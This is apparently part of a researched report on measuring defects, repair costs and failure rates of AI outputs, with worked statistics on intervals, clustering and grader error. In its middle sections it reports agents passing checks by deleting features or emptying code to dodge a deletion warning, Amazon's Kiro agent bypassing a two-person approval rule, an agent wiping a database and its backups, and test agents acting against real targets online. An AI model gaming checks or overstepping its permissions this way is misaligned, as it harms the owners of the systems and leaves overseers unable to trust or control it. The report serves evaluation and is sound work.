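METR's examples show that a more serious defect can be quicker to fix. One pull request failed two tests because it ignored settings that users had chosen, and METR estimated that fixing it would take 20 minutes. In another, the core function worked but the tests, documentation and formatting were inadequate, and METR estimated 30 minutes.

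Under the expected-time formula, all of these pull requests fall into a class that needs repair. The agent saves time only if instructing it and reviewing its work take less than 36 minutes (78 − 42). For the four that passed the tests, the limit is 52 minutes. A reviewer who knows the project might well manage that, but METR didn't measure review time in this study.

METR calls its estimates a "very rough/high variance, subjective judgement". The people who made them had not written the original code, and they compared the agent's work with a finished human solution. That comparison made defects easier to find than they would be for a maintainer who sees only the agent's version. Four pull requests are also too few for a reliable average.

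Both projects have unusually high standards, so the same code might need less work elsewhere. METR also used a basic agent that it had made little effort to optimise. The issues came from METR's timed trial, where programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI. METR thinks the extra work on tests and documentation may help explain that result.

### Maintainers' decisions on 296 pull requests

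In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four real maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark that scores solutions with automated tests. These issues were smaller than those in the earlier study, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

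The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. METR told them that the code had passed automated tests and asked them not to object if it came without tests of its own. METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these.

A maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that a pull request has a serious defect, since maintainers also rejected nearly a third of code that had already been good enough. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of that code they accepted, so a model with 34% of its work accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points before it.

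The correction is reasonable but may not remove all the bias. Maintainers might have recognised solutions already in their project, which would raise the human acceptance rate. The human authors had also usually revised their code after comments from reviewers, while the models had one attempt.

METR sorted the rejections by seriousness. The least serious reason was poor code quality, such as not following the project's style rules. Breaking other parts of the program was more serious, and failing to solve the original problem was the most serious. Claude Opus 4 had barely more work accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures shifted from failed automated tests to poor code quality alone. That shift could save a maintainer a lot of repair time even though the acceptance rate barely changed.

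METR checked whether the maintainers were rejecting pull requests over minor faults, such as style, by also asking how far each one had got towards being mergeable. It counted an answer of at least 80% as a success. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard. If the maintainers had rejected the models' work mostly over minor faults, the models' scores under this standard should have nearly matched their automated scores, but they were still only about half as high.

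Some rejections were probably over small problems. Before METR's correction, the looser standard narrowed the gap from 35 points to 24, so near misses account for about a third of it. The rest came from code that the maintainers thought needed more substantial work.

"80% of the way" is also hard to convert into minutes, because the last fifth of a solution could be a missing comment or an afternoon of debugging. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the code themselves, but it published no averages for either. The study is therefore better evidence of how often repair is necessary than of how much work it takes.

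METR thinks that better prompts and a chance for the models to respond to feedback could fix many of the problems.

### Letting a model make the repairs

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested what happens when coding agents get reports from an automatic checker that give the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. She and her team planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on printing messages from certain parts of the program. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times without the reports and five times with them.

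In the table, a run counts as repaired only if all its defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The last column is the cost per run divided by the share of runs repaired.

| Model | Repaired | Deleted the feature | Cost per run | Cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 26% | 10% | $0.18 | $0.70 |
| Haiku 4.5 with checker | 69% | 6% | $0.42 | $0.61 |
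| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 46% | 25% | $0.06 | $0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with checker | 90% | 2% | $0.17 | $0.19 |
| Fable 5.1 alone | 45% | 35% | $0.91 | $2.03 |
| Fable 5.1 with checker | 93% | 0% | $1.73 | $1.86 |

Used alone, Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest cost per successful repair, but it left more than half of the pull requests unrepaired. A person would have to find and fix those. Even at a few minutes each, that work would cost far more than the 11 cents per run that the checker added.

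The most common false repair was deletion. Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed the defect in 80% of its runs when it worked alone, but in 35% it did so by deleting the new feature. An evaluator who checked only whether the defect was gone would have ranked Fable 5.1 above Sonnet 5.5 (80% against 72%), although the two made about the same number of real repairs.

The checker also warned agents when they had deleted a file. When Fable 5.1 received the checker's other reports but not this warning, it deleted the feature in 14% of runs. Agents could get around the warning by keeping the file but removing its functional code. They did this in 21 Python runs across the whole study, and Wynter found these only by inspecting the changes. Repair cost therefore has to include the work of checking that the output was actually repaired.

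On five pull requests without defects, agents working alone also changed the code in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another five. With the checker, which reported no problems, they left the code unchanged every time. The instructions differed, however. Agents working alone were told to review the changes and fix any problems, which may have suggested that there were some.

Finding the defect was often the hard part for the models, as with human reviewers. Without the checker's reports, they repaired nearly every defect that was visible in the code itself, but they repaired defects that broke a project's architectural rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. With the reports, they succeeded in 35 to 45 of those runs, before checking whether the code compiled.

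A checker that reports only some of the defects can also lead an agent to leave the rest unfixed. In one pull request, four lines needed the same correction but the checker reported only one. Haiku 4.5 corrected only that line in four of its five runs, although it repaired all four lines in every run without the checker.

Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, and the checker already contained the rules that the planted defects broke. Her cost figures exclude licences and the work of writing those rules for each project. The results are good evidence that agents make repairs better when feedback shows where the defects are, but a company that hasn't written down its rules should expect a smaller benefit and a higher cost.

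### When an agent has to undo its own mistake

Repair is harder when an agent has already acted on its mistake, for example by changing the wrong customer's phone plan. For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such errors from agents' attempts at simulated tasks, then restored each situation to the moment after the error and let 12 models continue from there. A complete recovery meant undoing the error and finishing the task without breaking anything else. If there was a customer, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

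Some models needed many more calls per recovery than others. On 37 errors that the researchers knew to be fixable, and with a plan for the repair, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per complete recovery, Gemma-4-31B used 27, Qwen3-235B used 391 and Llama-3.3-70B used 415. These figures include calls from failed attempts, so they equal the average calls per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

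Attempts were typically short for every model, with medians of 7 to 12 calls. GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 54% of the errors, so its 21 calls per recovery correspond to about 11 per attempt. Llama-3.3-70B's 415 calls per recovery are about what a model would need if it also used 11 per attempt but succeeded once in 37 attempts. Measuring only the length of an attempt would show almost no difference between the two models.

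Llama-3.3-70B often undid the error but left the rest of the job unfinished. In one set of 18 fixable errors, it corrected ten but completed no recoveries, because the customer still didn't have what they had asked for. A repair rate based on corrections would look respectable, even though a person would still have to finish every one of those tasks.

Even the better figures depend on a plan that described the error and a tested way to undo it, so someone had already found the defect and worked out the repair. Across all 129 errors, telling the models that something had gone wrong, or exactly where, hardly changed how often they corrected it. Wynter's agents did much better when given a location and a goal, perhaps because a line of code is easier to rewrite than a completed transaction.

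The number of calls also doesn't determine how much a repair costs, since a call to a small model can cost much less than a call to a large one. Some errors have no repair cost to measure because nobody can undo them. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were irreversible and could not determine whether another 57 were. For an irreversible action, an evaluator should use the cost of the harm instead of a repair time.

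### Work passed on to colleagues

Someone other than the user often repairs an AI system's output. If an analyst spends ten minutes generating a report and a manager spends two hours correcting it, the analyst's records show a large time saving. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from surveys, in which people report their own time and guess how their colleagues work.

The best-known survey, run by BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies, and Stanford's Social Media Lab, asked 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% said they had received some in the past month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Recipients said they spent 1 hour and 56 minutes on each incident.

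Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of this work passed between colleagues at the same level. Eighteen percent of respondents received it from people who reported to them, and 16% from managers or others above them.

The two hours include time that colleagues would have spent fixing the work even if it had been written without AI. AB magazine quotes a BetterUp researcher as saying that each incident took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee. If that figure counts the full two hours per incident, the extra cost due to AI is closer to $32 a month.

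The figure's denominator is also unclear. BetterUp describes the $186 a month as a cost per employee and says it adds up to over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, but $186 a month for all 10,000 would be about $22 million a year. The smaller total makes sense only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, which is how BetterUp explains it elsewhere. Futurism's *AI Is Turning Workplaces Into Hopeless Gridlock* gives a total of $8.1 million for what appears to be the same survey.

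Managers seem to do more of this repair work than other employees. In Founder Reports' *Nearly Half of U.S. Workers Have Had to Fix a Coworker's AI-Generated Work* (2026), a survey of 2,078 US workers, 45% said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. The share was 57% among managers and more senior staff and 38% among other employees. Only 7% of all respondents said it happened regularly. Since managers review more work of every kind, the survey can't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

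Zapier (2026), a software company that sells AI tools, surveyed more than 1,100 US workers who use AI in large companies. The workers estimated that they spent 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing their own AI outputs, yet 92% said that AI made them more productive. Both can be true if AI saves them more than 4.5 hours a week elsewhere. Workers without AI training reported spending less time on corrections but were also less likely to say that AI helped, so a low repair time may only mean that someone uses the system less or checks its outputs less carefully.

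Recipients have a harder time finding defects when they don't know that a model wrote what they are reading. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI. If a manager thinks a careful colleague wrote a report that a model drafted, they may not check whether its sources exist, and then nobody spends time repairing the defect until a client finds it.

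## When defective outputs do and do not mean a failing system

If 20% of a system's outputs are defective, the system fails 20% of the time only if every defective output goes into use uncorrected and leaves someone without the service they needed. An evaluator can make these conditions explicit by calculating the failure rate as

failure rate = (*D* × *H* × *E*) + *N*

Here *D* is the share of outputs that are defective, *H* is the share of defective outputs that would cause a failure if nobody corrected them, and *E* is the share of these harmful outputs that escape review and repair. *N* is the share of uses that fail without any defect, such as sending the flawless English letter to a tenant who reads only Polish.

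The table applies the formula to the housing association's drafts, with *N* at zero and invented values for *H* and *E*.

| How the association uses the drafts | *D* | *H* | *E* | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software posts every draft, and all the defects are wrong dates | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Software posts every draft, and half the defective ones only break house style | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
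| An editor checks each date against the booking | 20% | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| An editor checks sums of money without access to the rent accounts | 20% | 100% | 70% | 14% |

### When a defect becomes a failure

The defect rate is closest to the failure rate when nobody reviews the outputs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported AI incidents. In one, Apple's software condensed BBC news alerts into a notification that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played. The software wrote and delivered the message in a single step, so nobody had a chance to correct it.

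A required review doesn't help either if the system can bypass it. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but its Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An evaluator should therefore measure how many defects reviewers catch, for example by slipping 50 letters with known mistakes into an editor's normal work.

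Reviewers also miss defects that are hard to see, such as an invented reference that looks real until someone tries to find the source. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report containing fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment to an Australian government department. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

In 152 of the 695 incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later steps in the work. Incident databases collect cases that went wrong and leave out most defects that an editor quietly corrected, so the 22% is not the rate at which reviewers miss errors. Wang and colleagues also warn that their counts do not measure how common each problem is in use.

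A defect that takes a long time to repair can be a failure for one party but not another. Suppose an association pays for an AI system to save time writing letters to tenants. If reviewing and repairing a draft takes at least as long as writing the letter from scratch, the tenant still gets a correct letter, but the association should count the draft as a failure because it saved no time.

Review also comes too late when the output is an action that nobody can undo. In another of the incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

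Defective outputs do not imply a failing system when review is part of normal use, the defects are easy to see and repairs are quick. Suppose an editor reads 30 draft letters to tenants a day, and a third of them have an obvious mistake that takes a minute to fix. The editor spends ten minutes a day fixing mistakes, and almost none of them reach a tenant. All three conditions have to hold. For example, a defect that is obvious and easy to fix will still reach the tenant if nobody reads the letter before it is sent.

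The conditions can also differ between defects in the same letter. An editor may catch nearly every wrong date but few wrong sums, so a single escape rate for all defects would be too high for dates and too low for sums. It is better to apply the formula to each type separately and count a letter once if it fails in more than one way.

### Fault counts and failure rates

A developer may report how many faults it has found or fixed instead of a defect rate. The best-known evidence against judging reliability by such counts is Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which found many faults that each surfaced about once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that fixing 100 of those faults prevents a tenth as many failures as fixing one fault that surfaces once in five years, provided that removing one fault doesn't change how often the others surface.

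At the other extreme, about 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the failures that people observed, according to Hatton (2001), *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*. A team that fixed faults in random order would probably spend most of its time on ones that hardly anyone would have noticed.

A long list of known faults can be a good sign. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had examined these modules thoroughly and removed their faults, while modules with few known faults may have had little testing. They had no data on testing effort to check this explanation, and they don't claim that the result applies to other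 systems.

If a developer says it fixed 300 problems in its latest AI model, the model may have been bad or the search for problems may have been thorough. A user needs to know how often the remaining faults will surface, which depends on how the model is used (its operational profile).

### One fault behind many defects

Many defects in a batch may come from one fault. For example, Anthropic's routing bug sent requests from many users to the wrong servers. Repairing such a fault at its source, by changing the model, the prompt or the software, prevents all the defects it would have caused.

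Suppose the housing association's date fault produces 40 wrong dates a month, and an editor takes one minute to correct each. If a programmer can fix the date format in two hours, the repair saves that much editing time in three months. If the 40 defects had 40 separate causes, each needing two hours of a programmer's time, the repairs would take 80 hours, and saving that much editing time would take ten years. The association would do better to let the editor correct those defects one by one.

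Grouping defects by cause also helps a developer predict how much a repair will lower the defect rate. Suppose 20 of 100 letters are defective, and 15 of those 20 have only a wrong date, all because of the same fault. Fixing that fault should lower the rate from 20% to about 5% on a similar batch. If some of the 15 also had other defects, the rate would fall less.

The cause of a defect can be much harder to find in a language model than a date format. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial defect that took months to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. Each use was harmless and easy to delete, but the pattern became more noticeable with later models.

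OpenAI found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common per response in that personality as elsewhere. Researchers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures.

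The habit had also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own outputs as training material helped reinforce the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and its outputs mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. The instruction could reduce how many of them users saw, but it didn't remove the underlying tendency from the model.

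Fixing an AI system also does not fix the outputs people are already using. Wang and colleagues describe a fault in code from Lovable, a tool that builds applications. The code reversed a security check, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the tool would protect new applications, but each existing one would still have to be repaired.

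### Why a fix needs retesting

A fix can fail to remove a fault or can introduce a new one. Hatton cites evidence that one in seven corrections to software was faulty. At that rate, about 14 of 100 fixes for Adams's 5,000-year faults would be faulty. If one of those 14 introduced a fault that surfaced every five years, it would add 0.2 failures a year, ten times the 0.02 that all 100 fixes could prevent. Leaving a rare, harmless fault alone can therefore be sensible.

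The one-in-seven figure comes from conventional software of several decades ago, so it may not apply to changes in prompts or model training. But retesting is harder with a language model. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that a conventional program that fails on an input will keep failing on it under the same conditions until someone removes the fault. A programmer can therefore check a fix by running that input again.

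A language model may answer the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next. If it gets a date wrong in 20% of its attempts at a letter, a single attempt after a fix has an 80% chance of getting the date right even if the fix did nothing. If the attempts are independent, it would take 14 correct ones in a row to bring the chance of such a false success below 5%.

The developer also has to retest requests that worked before. Suppose the programmer fixes the date fault by telling the model that the first number in a date is always the month. This works for dates from the booking software, but the model may now misread dates that tenants wrote in the British order. OpenAI faced a similar risk when it looked for other creatures the model overused. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every creature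 could have made the model worse at answering questions about animals.

Zhao recommends that a reliability claim specify the version of the service it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a language model, the version includes the model itself, the system prompt, document retrieval, safety filters and request routing. Repeating a full test after every small edit would be expensive, so he suggests lighter monitoring between full assessments. After the date fix, the association could check a few dozen appointment letters immediately and wait until the next full assessment to regrade letters of every type.

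### Small defects, large volumes and repairs by users

The distinction between defects and failures is harder to maintain for work that has to meet every requirement, because small defects can accumulate. A legal notice with six minor mistakes may be unusable until someone corrects all six. METR's reviewers found none of 15 pull requests ready to merge, although four had passed the automated tests.

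When someone reviews the work, accumulated defects usually make the repair longer. Six corrections at 30 seconds each take three minutes, still much less than the 12 minutes the editor needs to write a letter. But the editor could also miss a defect, and each extra one makes that more likely. If the editor has a 95% chance of catching each defect, independently of the others, the chance of catching all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. About 26% of such letters would still have at least one defect after review.

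The association can accept that result if the mistakes are lapses of house style. But if any one mistake would make an eviction notice invalid, 26% is the failure rate for notices with six possible defects, and the association has good reason to call the system unfit for that job. The accumulation argument is strongest when every requirement is essential.

Another objection is that a low failure rate can still affect many people. If a service handles 20 million conversations a day and fails in 0.01% of them, it fails 2,000 times a day, or 730,000 times a year. Reporting only the percentage makes it easy to overlook the people affected.

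Anyone who runs or regulates a large service therefore needs the total as well as the rate. But the total alone can't show that the system is unreliable, because even an excellent service will have many failures if enough people use it. Someone deciding whether to use the service needs to know the 0.01% failure rate and what happens to people when it fails.

Rare faults deserve more attention when a program has many users, but they still occur less often than common ones. If 10,000 customers each run a program all year, a fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of running time will appear about twice a year among them, and one that occurs once in five years will appear about 2,000 times. The more common fault still causes 1,000 times as many failures, so the rarer one is worth fixing first only if its consequences are far worse or its repair is far cheaper.

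The objection that companies can use "fixable" as an excuse is harder to answer. A company saves money when it leaves users to correct a defect, and the repair looks cheap only because the company doesn't pay for their time. If 100,000 users each spend one minute on a correction, they lose nearly 1,700 hours, while an engineer might have removed the fault in a 40-hour week.

Users may not report the problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed that people who used office software often couldn't distinguish its failures from their own misunderstandings, and often blamed themselves. They argued that people's acceptance of unreliable software had made the unreliability inevitable. If users didn't report failures, the developer would record few complaints and have little reason to fix the fault.

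Wang and colleagues also found that the person who gives an agent a task, the one it harms and the one who has to repair the damage are often different people. In one incident, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false result disappeared for three days and then came back. He could see the error but had no lasting way to correct it.

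An evaluator can guard against companies excusing defects as repairable by counting everyone's repair time, including that of users and other people the output affects. A defect should count as repairable only if someone has the information, access and time to repair it before it does harm. If a company relies on users to notice a defect, it should count the defect as escaped unless it has evidence that they do.

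### Actions that nobody can undo

When an AI system takes actions, even a very low defect rate can be too high. Suppose an agent that maintains databases destroys a database once in every 10,000 tasks, and the owner loses 1,000 hours of work each time. That averages six minutes per task. If 20% of the letters another system writes need a one-minute correction, the average is 0.2 minutes per letter. The agent's errors take up 30 times as much time per task, even though its error rate is 2,000 times lower.

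This calculation works only if the owner can eventually rebuild the database. Some losses, such as permanently deleted family photographs, cannot be repaired. For these, it makes more sense to set a limit on how often the loss may occur. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the required reliability should depend on the cost of failure. Their example is flight-control software in airliners, where the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

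The same mistake can be reversible in one setup and permanent in another. If a company keeps a database backup where the agent can't reach it, a wrongful deletion may take an afternoon to repair. If the agent has the same access to the backup as to the original, it can destroy both. Wang and colleagues conclude that an undo function can't simply be added later, because reversal depends on what the action left intact.

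Of the 60 incidents in which people could see a problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved highly autonomous agents. Such agents were involved in only about a third of all 695 incidents. The difference may partly reflect what journalists choose to report, but one would also expect it when an agent completes several steps before anyone looks at its work.

Some actions also affect people who never agreed to use the system. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The figures for individual models below come from AISI's counts, with the remaining cells calculated by subtraction.

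| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to prevent misuse. It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the permitted scope, but agents acted the same way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

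Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. Later agents also reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

Repair cost would be a misleading way to judge these actions. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first security alert, which is less time than many people spend correcting a bad report. But repair time leaves out the risk to people outside the test. A count of harm would also miss that risk, because AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

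For actions like these, an evaluator should grade severity by what could have happened if nobody had intervened, and count every run with an attempt, successful or not. That count should be separate from the ordinary defect rate, so that hundreds of harmless typing errors don't hide it. Estimating how often the same models would attempt such actions in ordinary use would require testing them on ordinary tasks, with the usual safeguards on and no access to real targets.

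## Sampling error, grader error and comparison with people

In the housing association's comparison of two letter-writing systems, System B had two critical defects in 100 letters and System A had none. If the two defects were in different letters and the systems were equally prone to critical defects, chance would put both defects on the same system about half the time. The result is very weak evidence that System A is safer.

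To compare two defect rates, a reader needs the counts behind each rate, an interval that allows for sampling error, the number of separate users or conversations the cases came from, and the grader's error rates. The reader also needs some assurance that the recorded defects are real.

### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The textbook formula for a defect rate *p* in a sample of *n* outputs is

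*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This works well enough for common defects but breaks down for rare ones. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Another option is the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval, which software calculates directly from the binomial distribution.

| Defective letters in 100 | Textbook formula | Wilson | Exact |
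|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The textbook formula gives a negative lower limit for the rate when there are two defects, and no uncertainty when there are none. The other two methods mostly agree. With 20 defective letters, the true rate could plausibly be about one and a half times the observed rate, but with two it could be three and a half times as high. Splitting defects by severity therefore leaves the most serious class, which has the fewest defects, with the least precise estimate.

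For grave failures, people usually care only about how high the rate could be. A one-sided 95% upper bound answers that question. As with claims in a response, the chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound for a clean test:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact version to a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. If a model gives no harmful response, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that responded harmfully to one request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of completing such a test without a failure.

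### How many conversations a claim needs

In Zhao's example, a billing service requires the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of failures of severity 3 or higher to be below 2.5% per conversation. If no conversations fail, the operator needs a sample of 119, the smallest *n* for which 0.975^*n* is below 5%. If one fails, the operator has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none, which raises the required sample to 188.

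The last column below shows how often a service with a true failure rate of 1%, well within the limit, would pass each test. All the figures assume independent conversations and a perfect grader.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a service with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% |
| 1 | 188 | 44% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% |
| 3 | 308 | 63% |

The smallest test takes the least work, but it would reject this good service 70% of the time. The operator should choose the size of the test in advance. Extending a 119-conversation test to 188 after seeing one failure gives the service a second chance to pass. A service that fails exactly 2.5% of the time would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

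Zhao gives a hypothetical result in which the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would produce roughly these figures. The service does not meet the requirement, although its estimated rate is below 2.5%. The result doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5%, so the operator may want to run a larger test.

Comparing two systems usually takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put that bound below 1%. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models.

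### Responses that are not independent

Two billing conversations with the same customer may both involve an unusual tariff that the model misreads. The second conversation then adds less information than one with a new customer would. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective sample size = number of responses ÷ design effect

Here *m* is the average number of responses per cluster, such as a conversation, user or prompt. The intraclass correlation *ρ* measures how alike responses in the same cluster are. If *ρ* is 0, every response counts in full, and if it is 1, each cluster counts as one response.

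*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, used 120 prompts and collected 20 responses to each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, and the 2,400 responses gave an effective sample size of only about 407. Doubling the number of responses to each prompt would have raised this only to about 434, while adding new prompts would have raised it much more.

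For the billing service, suppose each customer has three conversations in the test and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is then 1.4, so 119 conversations give about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the operator would need about 167 to match 119 independent ones. This calculation is good enough for planning, but Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. For the final bound, she recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters.

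The effect of dependence within conversations varies a lot between datasets. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that allowing for it made intervals at least 10% wider. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), measures that accumulate over a conversation had an effective sample size 1/27 of the number of turns. Separate conversations can be related too. *RAW* (2026) found that 92.9% of 36,410 logged conversations with GPT-4-Turbo came from an IP address that appeared more than once.

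The simplest remedy is to sample one conversation per customer. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole customers at random from the sample and recalculates the rate each time. Standard corrections for clustering tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. If a test has no failures, a bootstrap can't produce a useful bound, because every redrawn sample has no failures either.

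Clustering can help when two models answer the same prompts, because an evaluator can compare the models prompt by prompt, which largely cancels out differences in prompt difficulty.

The right interval also depends on which questions the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Collecting repeated answers to 120 prompts can establish how well a model does on those prompts, but it can't remove the uncertainty about untested ones.

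NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, notes that two AI models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who expects new questions needs the comparison on the wider population. The report also recommends mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Mixed models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data.

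Evaluators also have to count clusters and failures in the same unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's card for its 2023 model Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If a "case" was a prompt with at least one harmful response, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

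### Grader error and rare failures

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a severe failure, and a grader catches 90% of these failures (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 sound outputs. The reported failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and only about one flagged output in twelve is a real failure.

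The same grader would measure common defects well, reporting a rate of 18.8% if 20% of outputs were defective. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this grader, false alarms and missed defects cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. A developer who checks a grader against people on common defects may therefore be badly misled about how well it measures rare ones.

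Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits failure rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the true failure rate. But the evaluator has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the evaluator estimates it at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.3%, three times the true rate. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

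People can estimate the false-positive rate by checking the grader's verdicts on outputs they know to be sound. After 1,000 such checks, the estimate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the failure rate the evaluator wants to measure. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 checks. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty about the grader comes from its false positives.

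Having people read every output the grader flags usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs and find the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 failures, including those the grader missed. The evaluator can estimate the sensitivity by planting outputs with known severe failures, provided the planted failures resemble the real ones.

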